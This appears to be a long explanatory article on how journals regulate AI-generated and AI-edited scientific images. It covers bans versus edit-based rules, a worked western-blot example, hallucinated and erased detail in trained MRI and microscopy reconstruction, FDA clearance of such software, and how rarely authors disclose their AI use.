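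Cell Press's policy is closest to its parent company's. Manusights' *Cell AI policy* lists the same division between explanatory images and data images for the journal *Cell*, with a narrow editorial exception for cover art.

### Should journals ban the tool or judge the edit?

These policies combine three different positions, which rest on different arguments.

#### A ban for all figures

*Nature* banned AI-generated images and videos in June 2023. Artnet News' *Scientific Journal ‘Nature’ Says No to Publishing A.I.-Generated Images and Videos* reported that its editors thought generative AI undermined transparency, verification and attribution, and that they were also concerned about consent. Neither readers nor authors can trace what a model drew on to make a picture. A total ban is also simple, because authors don't have to judge whether a use of AI counts as illustration, enhancement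 or fabrication. AIhub's *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI* (2026) warns that generative AI tools blur the lines between the three.

Opponents reply that a diagram isn't evidence. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told *Nature* that the ethical issues are "very different" when an image is used to explain something rather than prove it. Mann also said AI could cheaply produce good illustrations for the many researchers who lack the money and skill to make them. AI drawings can be wrong, as the rat in *Frontiers* was, but human illustrators also make mistakes.

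That reply addresses the worry about false evidence but not the one about copyright. A publisher with legal concerns has a reason to ban AI diagrams even if they are all accurate. It could also address those concerns through licences, as Elsevier does for graphical abstracts, and apply its integrity rules only to images that need them.

#### A ban for data images only

Elsevier's journals take this position. The case for it is that generated pixels can't show what an instrument recorded, however realistic they look. In April 2026 the biologist Mikael Elias asked ChatGPT for western blots from an experiment in a *Nature* article, and got a convincing series from a single prompt. Bik said readers could easily miss the clues that the images were fake, and struggled to think of any case in which AI-generated images would be acceptable as primary evidence.

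A flat ban also means authors don't have to judge which changes are harmless, and they may judge badly. In April 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a study after readers noticed wrong numbers on a tape measure at the top of a figure. One of the authors wrote on PubPeer that the tape had been in the wrong position during an emergency procedure and that they had used AI to adjust its placement. The author called the wrong numbers "an unintended artifact". By this account, an edit meant to be cosmetic made the tape useless for measurement.

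Critics of the ban could cite the same case. According to the Japanese agency's guide, the journal already required that no feature in an image had been moved, so shifting the tape broke the rules whatever software did it. The AI also made the edit easier to catch, because if the author had moved the tape skilfully by hand, the numbers would have been right and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

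The ban is also weaker when a publisher exempts AI used as a research method, since an author can try to describe almost any enhancement as part of the method. Publishers can't just drop the exemption, because it covers legitimate imaging techniques, so editors still have to ask what the software did to the measurement.

#### A rule about the edit, whatever the tool

Supporters of the third position would ask only that question. The Japanese agency makes a similar argument in its guide: whether a process is appropriate depends on the purpose of the research, so it is extremely difficult to call any one method fraudulent in all cases. Known cases of fraud also support a tool-neutral rule. The doctored antibody pictures appear to come from copying and painting in ordinary software, and a ban on generative AI would have allowed them all. The *Journal of Cell Biology* still has its rule about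 features, and Enago's *Rockefeller University Press AI Guidelines* quotes the journal as asking authors to document AI-generated content and take responsibility for its accuracy.

One objection is that authors would be judging their own edits. A researcher who wants a cleaner figure has an incentive to see a smudge as dirt rather than data. Marc-Oliver Gewaltig, who co-founded an academic-writing consultancy, warned in the *Nature* article against tools that remove defects from images, including those built into Photoshop, because "the temptation is just too big". Springer Nature's framework has a mild form of this problem, since its risk levels depend on whether AI influences scientific judgement, and the author usually decides that.

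The 2004 rule largely avoids the problem because it forbids authors to enhance, hide, move, remove or introduce a feature, whether or not the edit changes the conclusion. Someone with the original file can often check for such edits without knowing the author's motives or software. This stricter version of the third position forbids nearly everything that a ban on AI in data images forbids, as well as the same edits made by hand.

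A tool ban still adds some protection, because instruction-based editors can alter bands that an author never asked them to change. With only the 2004 rule in place, that author would break it unknowingly, whereas Elsevier's policy would have prohibited using the editor in the first place. The two rules therefore work better together than either does alone, at least for data images.

#### Generative functions in ordinary software

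Bans on tools are hard to apply because one program can contain both conventional and AI functions. Photoshop, for example, has a brightness slider, a cloning tool and Generative Fill, which replaces a selected area with new pixels from an AI model. Elsevier tells authors to use "established image processing software" but doesn't name any, and its examples of generative AI are ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and the image generator DALL·E. A researcher could therefore remove a speck in Photoshop and believe that no AI was involved. Springer Nature bans generative images but reviews non-generative machine-learning edits case by case if the caption discloses them. This requires authors to know even more about their software, and few biologists could say whether a "remove" button is generative.

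Enforcement is hard too. An editor who sees only the finished figure usually can't tell how the author filled a patch of background. Even if the original file shows that a band has disappeared, comparing the two images may not reveal which function erased it. Proving that AI was used is an extra step, and it may be impossible. In the Central South University case, investigators found fabrication without making any finding about AI.

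Supporters of the ban fairly argue that most rules work mainly through people who want to obey them, so a clear prohibition can change what an honest student does even if no one could ever catch a breach. But a prohibition only guides people who can recognise what it covers. Publishers could make this clearer by banning the operation instead of the tool. Under such a rule, no author could use any program to replace measured pixels in a data image with pixels that software has made up. This would prohibit Generative Fill, the cloning tool and the brush that blends away blemishes, but allow the brightness slider. The method exemption would still need its own rule, because some trained imaging tools also add detail.

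Gewaltig's advice to authors is stricter than any of these policies: if you don't understand what a tool is doing to your image, "don't use it".

### One blot, four edits

Suppose a blot shows a strong band, which is the protein the researchers were looking for, and a faint band below it that they can't explain. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the background is 235, the faint band 215 and the strong band 40. There is also a dust speck in an empty corner.

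**(a) The author brightens the whole image evenly.** Every policy that addresses brightness allows this with ordinary software, within limits. If the author adds 30 to each pixel, the background reaches 255, the faint band 245 and the strong band 70. The faint band is harder to see but still there. If the author adds 45, the background and the faint band both reach 255 and the band disappears, which breaks the 2004 rule and the later rules based on it at Elsevier, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Nature Portfolio journals also require the same adjustment on any control images, so an author can't brighten only the blot with the unwanted band.

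Elsevier and Springer Nature disagree on whether authors may use an AI tool to brighten an image. Elsevier forbids it. Springer Nature's guidance lists brightness and contrast adjustments among the permitted uses of generative tools, as long as they don't obscure the original information. Elsevier's rule is safer for editors that rebuild the picture, while Springer Nature's makes sense for an AI assistant that only moves the slider in a conventional program.

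**(c) The author removes the dust speck with generative fill.** The rules differ most on this edit. Editors were already arguing in the mid-2000s about whether an author could clone dirt out of a gel image. The 2004 rule forbids the edit because the author has removed a feature and can't be sure it was dust. *JAMA* forbids deleting individual elements, and *Science* forbids altering any part of an image selectively. *Nature*'s policy lists "cloning and healing tools" as unacceptable, according to *Image modification in scientific publications*, a blog post comparing journal rules. Springer Nature would require the publisher's approval for the AI edit.

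Elsevier bars this removal of a dust speck because it uses AI on a data image. Its policy is less clear if the author used a cloning brush instead. Elsevier's general image policy forbids removing a feature but accepts manipulation "for improved clarity", and an author could claim that removing dust improves clarity. *The BMJ*'s rule on cleaning seems to allow the edit if the legend describes it. Under PLOS's AI rule, as the *Nature* article reports it, whether the edit is allowed would also depend on disclosure. Rockefeller's categories offer a sensible way to judge the edit afterwards. If the speck really was dust, the edit was inappropriate but not fraudulent. The author could have avoided these questions by leaving the speck in the image and mentioning it in the legend.

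**(b) The author crops the blot.** Whether this is allowed depends on where the edges fall, and AI is irrelevant. All the journals that address cropping accept a crop that keeps both bands. A narrow strip around the strong band would hide the extra one and make the antibody look more specific than it is. Rossner and Yamada used a similar strip as an example of a false impression. *JAMA* forbids crops that selectively eliminate relevant information. Nature Portfolio requires authors to keep "all important bands", which leaves open whether a faint, unexplained band is important.

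*The EMBO Journal* has the same requirement and adds that authors should leave several band-widths of space above and below the band of interest. This margin is easier to check than whether a band is important, but an extra band further away can still be cropped out. Nature Portfolio publishes the unprocessed blot alongside the accepted paper, so readers can look for such bands themselves.

**(d) The author removes the faint band.** None of these publishers' rules would allow this, whatever software the author used. Rossner and Yamada used almost the same example and called it a misrepresentation, even if the author believes the band is irrelevant. The extra band might come from an antibody that sticks to the wrong protein, or from a second form of the right one, and either would matter to a scientist trying to repeat the experiment. If removing the band makes the record inaccurate, the edit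 meets the usual definition of falsification.

Disclosure can't make this edit acceptable, though it might for the removal of a speck, because a legend saying that the author had deleted an unexplained band would tell readers that the figure no longer shows the result. Without such a legend, edits (c) and (d) look the same on the page, since both leave a patch of plausible grey background. This is the best argument for forbidding the harmless edit too, because if journals let authors paint over dust, a reader who finds a painted patch can't tell whether it once held a band.

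## Denoising and reconstruction by trained models

Elsevier's exemption for AI that forms part of the research method covers the growing use of trained models to clean up noisy images. A hospital can shorten an MRI scan and have a model clean up the noisier image. A biologist can dim the light to avoid harming living cells, then use a model to restore the image. The model may add or remove a lesion, even though neither user wants to change what the image shows.

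Researchers call such errors hallucinations, though they disagree about what the word covers. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) includes both invented lesions and real ones that vanish. *DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on nuclear medicine, counts only additions and treats a missing lesion as an ordinary error. Both kinds matter here because the label makes no difference to a patient whose tumour disappears from the scan.

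### What the instrument cannot register

Engineers describe imaging with a short equation:

*y* = *Ax* + *n*

Here *x* is a perfect picture of the object, written as a list of pixel values. *A* is a table of numbers that describes the instrument, and multiplying *x* by *A* gives the data the instrument would record without noise. *n* is random noise, and *y* is the data the instrument actually records. The software has to recover *x* from *y* and at least an approximate version of *A*.

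An MRI scanner measures how strongly wave patterns of different widths and directions are present in the picture, and software converts these measurements into an image. An accelerated scan skips some of the measurements.

Some features of *x* may leave no trace in *y*. If *Av* = 0 for some pattern *v*, then *A*(*x* + *v*) = *Ax* + *Av* = *Ax*, so the instrument records the same data whether or not the object contains *v*. The set of all such patterns is called the null space of *A*. If *v* appears in the finished image, the software must have supplied it, and a trained model supplies it from what it learned in training.

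In the smallest example, a noiseless instrument records only the average of two pixels, so *A* = (½, ½). A flat object (10, 10) and an object with a bright spot (4, 16) both give 10. A model trained on smooth images returns (10, 10) in both cases and loses the bright spot, while a model trained on images full of bright spots might return (4, 16) in both cases and invent a spot in the flat object.

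The obvious safeguard is to put the output back through *A* and compare the result with *y*. This catches an output of (10, 12), which averages 11, but it can't catch the lost spot, because (10, 10) averages exactly 10, as do (4, 16), (9, 11) and (0, 20). *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) made the same distinction between errors that conflict with the data, which software can correct without knowing the true object, and errors in the null space, which it can't. *HalluGen* (2025) uses a diffusion model to deliberately produce both kinds of error for testing detection methods.

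Making the output look realistic can also increase its average error. Suppose the flat object (10, 10) and the spotted one (4, 16) are equally likely. If the software returns (7, 13), each pixel is off by 3 either way, and the squared errors add up to 18. If it returns (10, 10), they add up to 0 half the time and 72 the other half, for an average of 36. The guess with the smallest average squared error therefore shows a half-strength spot that neither object has, and a realistic guess has twice that error. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result of this kind from 2018, which suggests that pursuing realism increases the risk of hallucination.

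A diffusion model generates one plausible object, and different starting noise can produce another, so a user can run the model many times and compare the results. If a spot appears in only half the runs, that disagreement is a useful warning. But if the training images contained no bright spots, every run may return (10, 10), and the agreement gives no information about the object.

Iagaru and colleagues also prove a limit on the accuracy of every method, whether or not it uses AI. If two realistic objects both fit the data, whatever the software returns will be wrong about at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. The two objects that differ most therefore set the limit. In the two-pixel case they are √72, or about 8.5, apart, so the worst error is at least 4.2. More training doesn't remove this limit unless there is good reason to rule out one of the objects; without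 such a reason, more measurements are needed.

### Experiments on invented and lost detail

The 2020 fastMRI challenge asked teams to reconstruct scans from incomplete data, and even some of the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinations. Another early worry was instability. Haller et al. describe a study in which precisely designed noise in the input visibly changed the output, but they consider such noise extremely unlikely in a real scanner.

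Iagaru and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits. They blurred and shrank the pictures, then trained the same network three times to restore them, with no noise, some noise and twice as much. On the first 100 test pictures, the network trained without noise produced no false digits, and the number of false digits rose with the noise. One network turned a 4 into a 9, and the 9 still matched the shrunken input to within the noise. The team had left every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set, but the noise-free network restored those digits too, so gaps in the training data can't fully explain the false digits.

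They then simulated brain MRI scans accelerated eightfold. They pasted blood vessels or a pineal cyst into real scans, keeping only the part of each addition that the accelerated scan would not register. The results still looked like real brains. A standard reconstruction network returned nearly the same picture with or without the addition, and the cyst didn't appear. A larger mass from another scan, however, left a clear trace in the data, so software whose output must match the data could not have invented it. The simulation was harsher than normal practice, because it used a single receiving coil and most commercial products accelerate scans only two- to fourfold.

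Haller et al. show a similar loss in a patient. A standard scan showed what were probably tiny brain metastases. They were missing from a follow-up scan made with a commercial AI method, and a later standard scan showed them again. The reviewers checked that differences in slice position and angle didn't explain this. Anyone who read only the middle scan might have thought the metastases had gone.

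They also show that an experimental sharpening model improved the contrast between grey and white matter in scans from an old, weak machine, but added a false lesion, enlarged one fluid-filled space and erased a smaller one next to it. The usual quality measures, which compare signal with noise over a large area, might have improved even though the image had become less useful for diagnosis.

Hakim and colleagues, quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, report the most worrying figures for a commercial product, the Siemens reconstruction tool Deep Resolve Boost. They rated image quality as good or fair in 94.5% of cases but found new artefacts in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. An artefact can be anything in an image that doesn't correspond to anatomy, and most may look nothing like disease, so Iagaru and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence that hallucinations are common. But some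 artefacts could be mistaken for disease. In two patients, false marks in the temporal lobes resembled lesions, and other images from the same examinations showed that there were none.

Haller et al. are more reassuring, concluding that hallucinations are probably rare at normal settings and that nobody has reported them with commercial tools under recommended protocols. That is hard to reconcile with Hakim's artefacts, or with the vanished metastases in their own review, unless the settings in those cases were unusual. One of the reviewers holds stock or options in Subtle Medical, which sells such software, and another runs a company called AI Medical. They nonetheless acknowledge how little evidence there is. Of the 93 studies of certified tools they cover, 94% rated how the images looked and only 29% clearly tested whether small lesions were preserved.

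Experimental methods have the same gap. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reviewed 263 studies and found that only 21.7% recorded any assessment by a human reader. Of the 63 studies that stated how much they accelerated the scan, 11 recorded hallucination or unstable accuracy as a failure. Such failures may be rare, or few researchers may have looked for them. Most studies relied on numerical scores, which *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) warns don't directly assess whether the visible details are true.

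Software that counts lesions could make testing cheaper, but it also misses small lesions. *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?* (2026) tested four such programs on full-quality brain scans, where they found between 12% and 44% of the lesions smaller than 3 mm. Even the best program missed more than half of these lesions in the original scans, so it can't be used to check whether a reconstruction has erased the ones it missed. The study found that this program did do better on reconstructed scans than on the thick, coarse slices a faster scan would produce. No reconstruction method matched the full-quality scan, and one trained method did no better than ordinary interpolation between neighbouring pixels.

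### Faster scans and better detection

The benefits are easier to measure. A shorter scan is more comfortable for the patient, who has less time to move and blur the image, and it frees the machine sooner for the next patient. Haller et al. cite a study of 7,346 examinations in which one tool cut scanning time by up to 53% and the time patients spent in the room by up to 41%. Another tool cut scanning time by up to 27% but barely changed room time, because staff still had to position each patient and prepare the scan.

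Some studies have checked diagnoses as well as image quality. *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols* compared standard, twofold and fourfold accelerated scans of the same 88 patients. Four radiologists detected 98–100% of rotator cuff tears at twofold acceleration and 95–98% at fourfold, with almost no false alarms at either speed. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on a study of 211 people, 79 of whom had a confirmed stroke. In that study, scans taken four times as fast were interchangeable with conventional ones on most quality measures.

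Trained models can also help readers find small lesions. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2*-Weighted Images* (2025), Asari, Yasaka and colleagues found that a model that increased resolution improved detection of tiny brain bleeds in a study of 69 patients. They used a different type of MRI scan as the reference, which is a good design because a second measurement can distinguish between structures that look the same in the first. The same group reported better detection of brain metastases in a study of 47 patients in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (2025). Both studies compared the new model with another trained reconstruction, so they don't show how either reconstruction compares with an unprocessed scan.

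The evidence for diffusion models is thinner. *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) took finished scans, discarded half the data and reconstructed the rest. One neuroradiologist, who didn't know which images were which, rated the visibility of brain structures in 80 people at an average of 4.9 in the reconstructed images and 4.8 in the standard ones. A second reader, who saw 21 of the cases, found the standard images less noisy but found no other significant difference. These ratings show that the reconstructed images looked good, but not that a doctor would have found the same strokes in them.

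Sharper images don't always help. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, a study of 25 patients' eye sockets, the trained reconstruction made edges steeper. But the two readers were no more confident about detecting lesions, and the more experienced one preferred the conventional images for detail inside tissues.

Models that clean up noisy PET scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, could also reduce patients' radiation exposure by letting hospitals use less tracer. Xia and colleagues show a case where such a model generated false lesions. They suggest using measured hallucination rates to set a minimum dose, but admit that nobody yet knows what rate would be unacceptable.

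A model can shift measurements even when it neither adds nor removes a lesion. Haller et al. cite a study of multiple sclerosis in which accelerated scans lowered the measured volume of the whole brain by 0.9% and raised that of the thalamus, a structure deep inside the brain, by 4%. Healthy controls lose about 1% of brain volume a year, and people with Alzheimer's disease lose about 3%. A clinic that switched to accelerated scans between two visits could therefore mistake a difference caused by the new method for a change in the patient's brain.

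### How regulators clear the software

In the United States, most of these tools are class II devices, the middle of three risk classes. Makers typically bring them to market by filing a 510(k) notification with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which they must show that the new product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists GE's Deep Learning Image Reconstruction as a computed tomography X-ray system, the category for CT scanners. According to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), authorizations of AI reconstruction and image-processing software have grown by about 25% a year since 2018.

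The evidence usually comes from bench tests and a study with radiologists. Innolitics, a consultancy that summarises FDA filings, describes an early GE clearance in *K183202* (2019). Nine radiologists assessed 60 past cases covering the head, body, heart and blood vessels. For a later version, *K193170* (2019) describes seven radiologists rating the diagnostic quality of 60 cases on a five-point scale. GE also scanned phantoms (manufactured objects with known contents) to test whether faint details remained visible and brightness values stayed accurate. For a newer product, tested in a similar way on a larger scale, Innolitics' *SubtleHD-CT (1.x)* lists three kinds of phantom, scanners from several makers and 270 patient cases, which radiologists checked for artefacts that could affect care.

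Phantom tests can catch a lost detail because the testers know what is inside the phantom. Ratings of patient images are much weaker evidence, because a radiologist who sees a clean (10, 10) has no reason to mark it down, even if the patient had a bright spot. Innolitics notes that GE's reader study supported the claim that the product was equivalent to the older software, but didn't quantify any improvement in diagnostic accuracy.

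Equivalence is a reasonable standard if the older software also had faults. Proving that small lesions remain visible would also take a lot of data. If testers examined 300 small lesions and none disappeared, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of loss was below about 1%, assuming the lesions were independent. A 60-case study covering several parts of the body is unlikely to include that many. But makers could select cases with small lesions, and Haller et al. want future studies to test for such lesions across hospitals and manufacturers.

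In a talk titled *Regulatory Science for Evaluation of Medical Imaging Devices*, FDA scientist Ghammraoui (2023) listed trained CT reconstruction and denoising among the agency's research subjects. The sFRC method could be added to bench testing. In this method, experts or imaging theory define what counts as a hallucination, and software then searches test images for more examples.

Radiologists can do little to check the software once their hospital has installed it. With tools built into a scanner, they often cannot see the data that went into the model. Add-on tools work on finished images, so radiologists can compare each image before and after processing. In either case, the hospital usually has no full-length scan for comparison, because the software was meant to avoid the need for one. Haller et al. warn that radiologists might still be held responsible for judging the software.

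### What microscopists ask of authors

Biologists use these models for a similar reason. Strong light is toxic to living cells, so researchers often have to work with dim, noisy images (Laine, Jacquemet and Krull, 2021, *Imaging in focus*). An early solution, CARE, learns from pairs of noisy and clean images. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, later methods such as Noise2Noise and Noise2Void learned to remove noise without any clean images.

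Authors who publish such images are generally expected to validate the model on matched images, from the same kind of specimen and the same kind of microscope. A model that learned from one cell structure may impose that structure's shape on another. *DeepCristae, a CNN for the restoration of mitochondria cristae* describes a network that restores the inner folds of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and warns that using it on other specimens may give invalid results. Its developers also trained ten versions on different samples from the same 24 images and got consistent results on test images. This consistency rules out some chance effects of training, but ten models trained on smooth images would all return (10, 10). Only a comparison with a cleaner image of the same object can reveal the missing spot, so a laboratory that trained its model without clean images still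 needs some for testing.

Authors should also supply the unprocessed images. Readers can then see whether a faint structure was visible before the model enhanced it, and try another method on the same data. If the structure appears only after processing, the authors need other evidence that it exists.

Authors should not measure brightness in an enhanced image unless they have shown that the method preserves it. In fluorescence microscopy, brightness often indicates the amount of a protein. If a model changes the brightness of two pixels from (4, 16) to (10, 10), a researcher who measures the second pixel gets 10 instead of 16. The total is still 20, so a measurement across both pixels would be correct, but many models don't guarantee that the total stays the same. A researcher who needs intensities should take them from the original file.

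### Where enhancement ends and invention begins

Several tests could determine which enhanced images a rule allows. The table applies five of them to the two-pixel instrument, first when the model removes a real spot and then when it adds a false one.

| Test | Object (4, 16), output (10, 10) | Object (10, 10), output (4, 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user only want a clearer picture? | Passes | Passes |
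| Does the output fit the data? | Passes | Passes |
| Is the output free of added patterns that the instrument can't register? | Passes | Fails |
| Do the data rule out other realistic objects? | Fails | Fails |
| Does the method get such cases right when testers know the answer? | Fails | Fails |

Intentions distinguish honest researchers from frauds, but readers can't learn anything about the pixels from them. Knowing whether the tool uses AI doesn't help either, because a simple formula that copies the average into both pixels also returns (10, 10). Requiring the output to fit the data is worthwhile because it rules out results such as (10, 12), but it doesn't prevent either error in the table.

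A ban on added patterns is stricter but can still allow a misleading image. By the definitions in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, a basic mathematical solution that makes no assumptions about the object contains no hallucination. For the two-pixel instrument, that solution is (10, 10). The software has added nothing, but a reader who sees two equal pixels may conclude that there is no bright spot. Printing one wide pixel with the value 10 would be more honest, because it would show how much the instrument could resolve.

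A better test is whether the data rule out other realistic objects. Iagaru and colleagues turn this into a practical procedure. They replace a suspicious detail with a plausible alternative and check whether the data would have been the same. If so, the detail isn't evidence. In the two-pixel case, the spot fails this test and the total of 20 passes. The procedure needs the raw data and a good mathematical description of the instrument, and it currently works only for instruments that a linear equation like the one above can describe.

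It also depends on what counts as realistic, which is the main point of dispute. Supporters of trained reconstruction can argue that anatomy limits the possibilities. If no tissue could produce (4, 16), then (10, 10) is a sound conclusion even though the instrument recorded only the average. Haller et al. point out that compressed sensing, an older technique that also fills gaps using assumptions about images, caused similar fears and is now standard. But doctors order scans to find abnormalities, and a model has usually been trained on far fewer examples of a rare tumour than of healthy tissue.

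Tests with known answers can show whether a model is reliable enough for a particular use, provided the testers score rare cases separately. Suppose they test the smooth-image model on 1,000 objects, of which 990 are flat and 10 have a bright spot. The model always returns (10, 10), so it is right 99% of the time but misses every spot. A hospital could reasonably use it to measure total brightness, but not to look for spots. Similarly, a journal could accept an enhanced micrograph as a picture of a cell, but ask for a second measurement before an author claims a structure that appears only in the enhanced version.

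## What authors must disclose, and whether they do

Readers can't tell from an enhanced micrograph what the model changed, so journals rely on the author to explain it. Most journals now ask for some statement about AI, usually the name of the tool and the reason for using it. That may be enough for text polished with AI, but it gives readers very little to check when an image has been edited.

### What a reader needs to know about an edit

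Journal editors on the panel behind *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) wanted authors to identify the tool, its version and developer, the date, the purpose and the affected content. One of them, Hswen, also wanted them to include their prompts.

The author should say whether the software denoised, sharpened or filled in part of the image, which matters more than the software's brand. The author should also give the version, because a company can replace the model behind a product without renaming the product, and state which region changed, so that readers know which pixels still depend on the measurement. Tools that take typed instructions often change areas the instructions didn't mention, so the author has to compare the result with the original to find out which region changed.

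Stating the purpose of an edit helps readers judge whether the edit suited the claim. For example, a model that makes outlines easier to see may be unsuitable for measuring brightness. Listing the settings and prompts helps others repeat the work. But a generative model can return a different picture from the same prompt, so the author also needs to say where the original file is.

Glickman, another editor on the panel, pointed out that authors can bias their conclusions by trying several models and then choosing an output. A biologist who runs five denoisers and publishes the result that shows a faint structure most clearly should report all five.

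Here is a sample caption for a legitimate learned enhancement, with invented details:

> **Figure 2. Mitochondria in a living cell, fluorescence microscopy.** Left: the image as the camera recorded it. Right: the same image after denoising with [model, version]. We applied the model at its default settings to the whole field to make the outlines easier to see, and tried no other model. We trained the model on 40 pairs of dim and bright images of this cell type from the same microscope and tested it on 10 further pairs (Supplementary Figure 1). We measured brightness only in the unprocessed image. The original files and trained model are available at [repository, accession number].

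A reader can compare the two panels, look up the tests and download the original. A journal short of space could move the training details to the Methods section, but the note that the right-hand panel is denoised should stay in the caption, because people copy figures into talks and review articles without the Methods.

### What Elsevier, the ICMJE and COPE require

Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* requires a separate declaration just before the references. In it, authors name the tool, state why they used it, confirm that they reviewed the output and take responsibility for the article. Authors who used AI to make a diagram must also name the tool and version in the caption and explain how they used it. If they used AI as a research method, they must describe that use reproducibly in the Methods section.

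A denoised micrograph would come under the last of these rules. In its table of image types, Elsevier lists only the Methods section as the place to disclose such imaging, but in a general answer on the same page it asks for a caption note whenever generative AI has altered an image. Both of its sample captions are for diagrams.

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which expanded its guidance on AI with a new section in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* recommends that journals ask at submission whether authors used AI, including image creators, and that authors who did explain how in both the cover letter and the appropriate part of the paper. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that authors should name the tool and its purpose. Journals can be more specific about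 where in the paper this belongs. Universitas Gadjah Mada's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which uses very similar wording, directs authors to report AI figure generation in the Methods.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals and publishers. Under its position statement (COPE, 2023), authors who use AI in the "production of images or graphical elements" must state in the Methods or a similar section which tool they used and how.

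The table compares these texts with the details a reader needs.

| Detail | Elsevier, for AI in research methods | ICMJE | COPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Required | Required | Required |
| Version | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Operation | Required, in reproducible detail | Required in general terms | Required in general terms |
| Region affected | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
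| Purpose | Not mentioned separately | Required | Not mentioned separately |
| Settings or prompt | Implied by "reproducible" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Location of the original | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Elsevier warns authors who use AI to help make charts that editors may ask for the original, unprocessed images. It also advises authors to keep prompts, outputs and logs from manuscript preparation. But an author could satisfy the ICMJE and COPE by writing "We used [tool] to improve image clarity", and readers could not tell from that sentence whether the tool had altered a band.

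The ICMJE warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Retraction Watch reports in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that COPE's revised guidelines list "undisclosed involvement" of AI among the forms of misrepresentation that justify retraction. Read literally, that wording could cover an AI grammar check, which Elsevier doesn't ask authors to declare.

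### Where an edited data image fits

Publishers have tried to agree on a vocabulary for these statements. STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) sorts the uses into nine categories and leaves each publisher to decide what to allow and what authors must declare. Three of the categories concern images:

- making or editing images "for illustrative purposes only"
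- making or editing visualisations of research data or results
- presenting AI-generated content as original data, which STM had already recommended prohibiting in 2023.

The classification doesn't suit altered blots. Suppose an author uses AI to remove an unexplained band. The first category doesn't apply because the image isn't merely illustrative. The third covers content generated "wholesale" without any basis in original data, but most of this blot is real. That leaves the second category, which also covers AI-drawn bar charts, so an author could truthfully select it while hiding a falsification. The classification also excludes AI used in the research itself, such as a denoiser that runs during imaging.

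STM, COPE, the International Science Council and the Global Young Academy are supporting work on a shared standard. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft text, which was released for consultation in July. The draft would require authors to disclose when AI "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. Authors would ask whether a colleague in the field would reasonably need to know about the AI use to assess the work. Spellchecking, polishing and formatting would generally be exempt.

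This test works well for a denoised micrograph, since a colleague would obviously want to know about the change, but less well for removing a speck of dust. An author who is sure the speck was dust will consider the edit cosmetic, and a reader who can't see the original can't check. A standard could avoid this problem by requiring authors to disclose any AI change to a data image, however small.

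The draft lists 18 research tasks, including data creation, data cleaning, data visualisation, and figure or image generation. No task name mentions altering an existing image, though Weaver and colleagues suggest that individual fields could add sub-categories. They also ask how authors should report their checks. A statement such as "The authors reviewed all AI-generated content" is hard to test. A statement that a named author had compared every enhanced image with its original would be more useful, but some researchers consider this level of reporting excessive.

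The consultation closed on 16 October 2026. According to STM's *AI disclosure in research*, a final round on a draft standard was due by the end of the year.

### How many authors disclose

Nearly all the evidence on compliance concerns text. The most direct comparison of detected and disclosed AI use comes from the American Association for Cancer Research, which requires authors to disclose AI use and ran a text detector on manuscripts submitted to its journals. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, relays *Nature*'s report that 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024 contained text that was probably AI-written, and that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use. In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of 7,177 abstracts, while authors disclosed AI use in only 9% of all submissions. Even if all those disclosures were for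 flagged abstracts, three-quarters of the flagged abstracts had none.

Other medical journals report similarly low disclosure. BMJ Group made disclosure mandatory in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence*, counted 1,431 disclosures in 25,114 manuscripts submitted between then and November, or 5.7%. The summary of the published version, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), compares this with earlier figures of 28% to 76%. Some of the gap arises because the higher figures come from surveys of researchers' AI use in general, and someone who uses a chatbot at work hasn't necessarily used it on a particular paper.

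The JAMA Network journals ask every author directly whether they used AI. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI in Medical Journals* that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of the 82,829 manuscripts submitted between September 2023 and May 2025. The monthly figure rose from 1.6% to 4.2%.

The gap between AI use and disclosure is widest in published papers. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI writing help. The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025. They estimated from statistical patterns in the wording that only one in 40 papers that used AI disclosed it.

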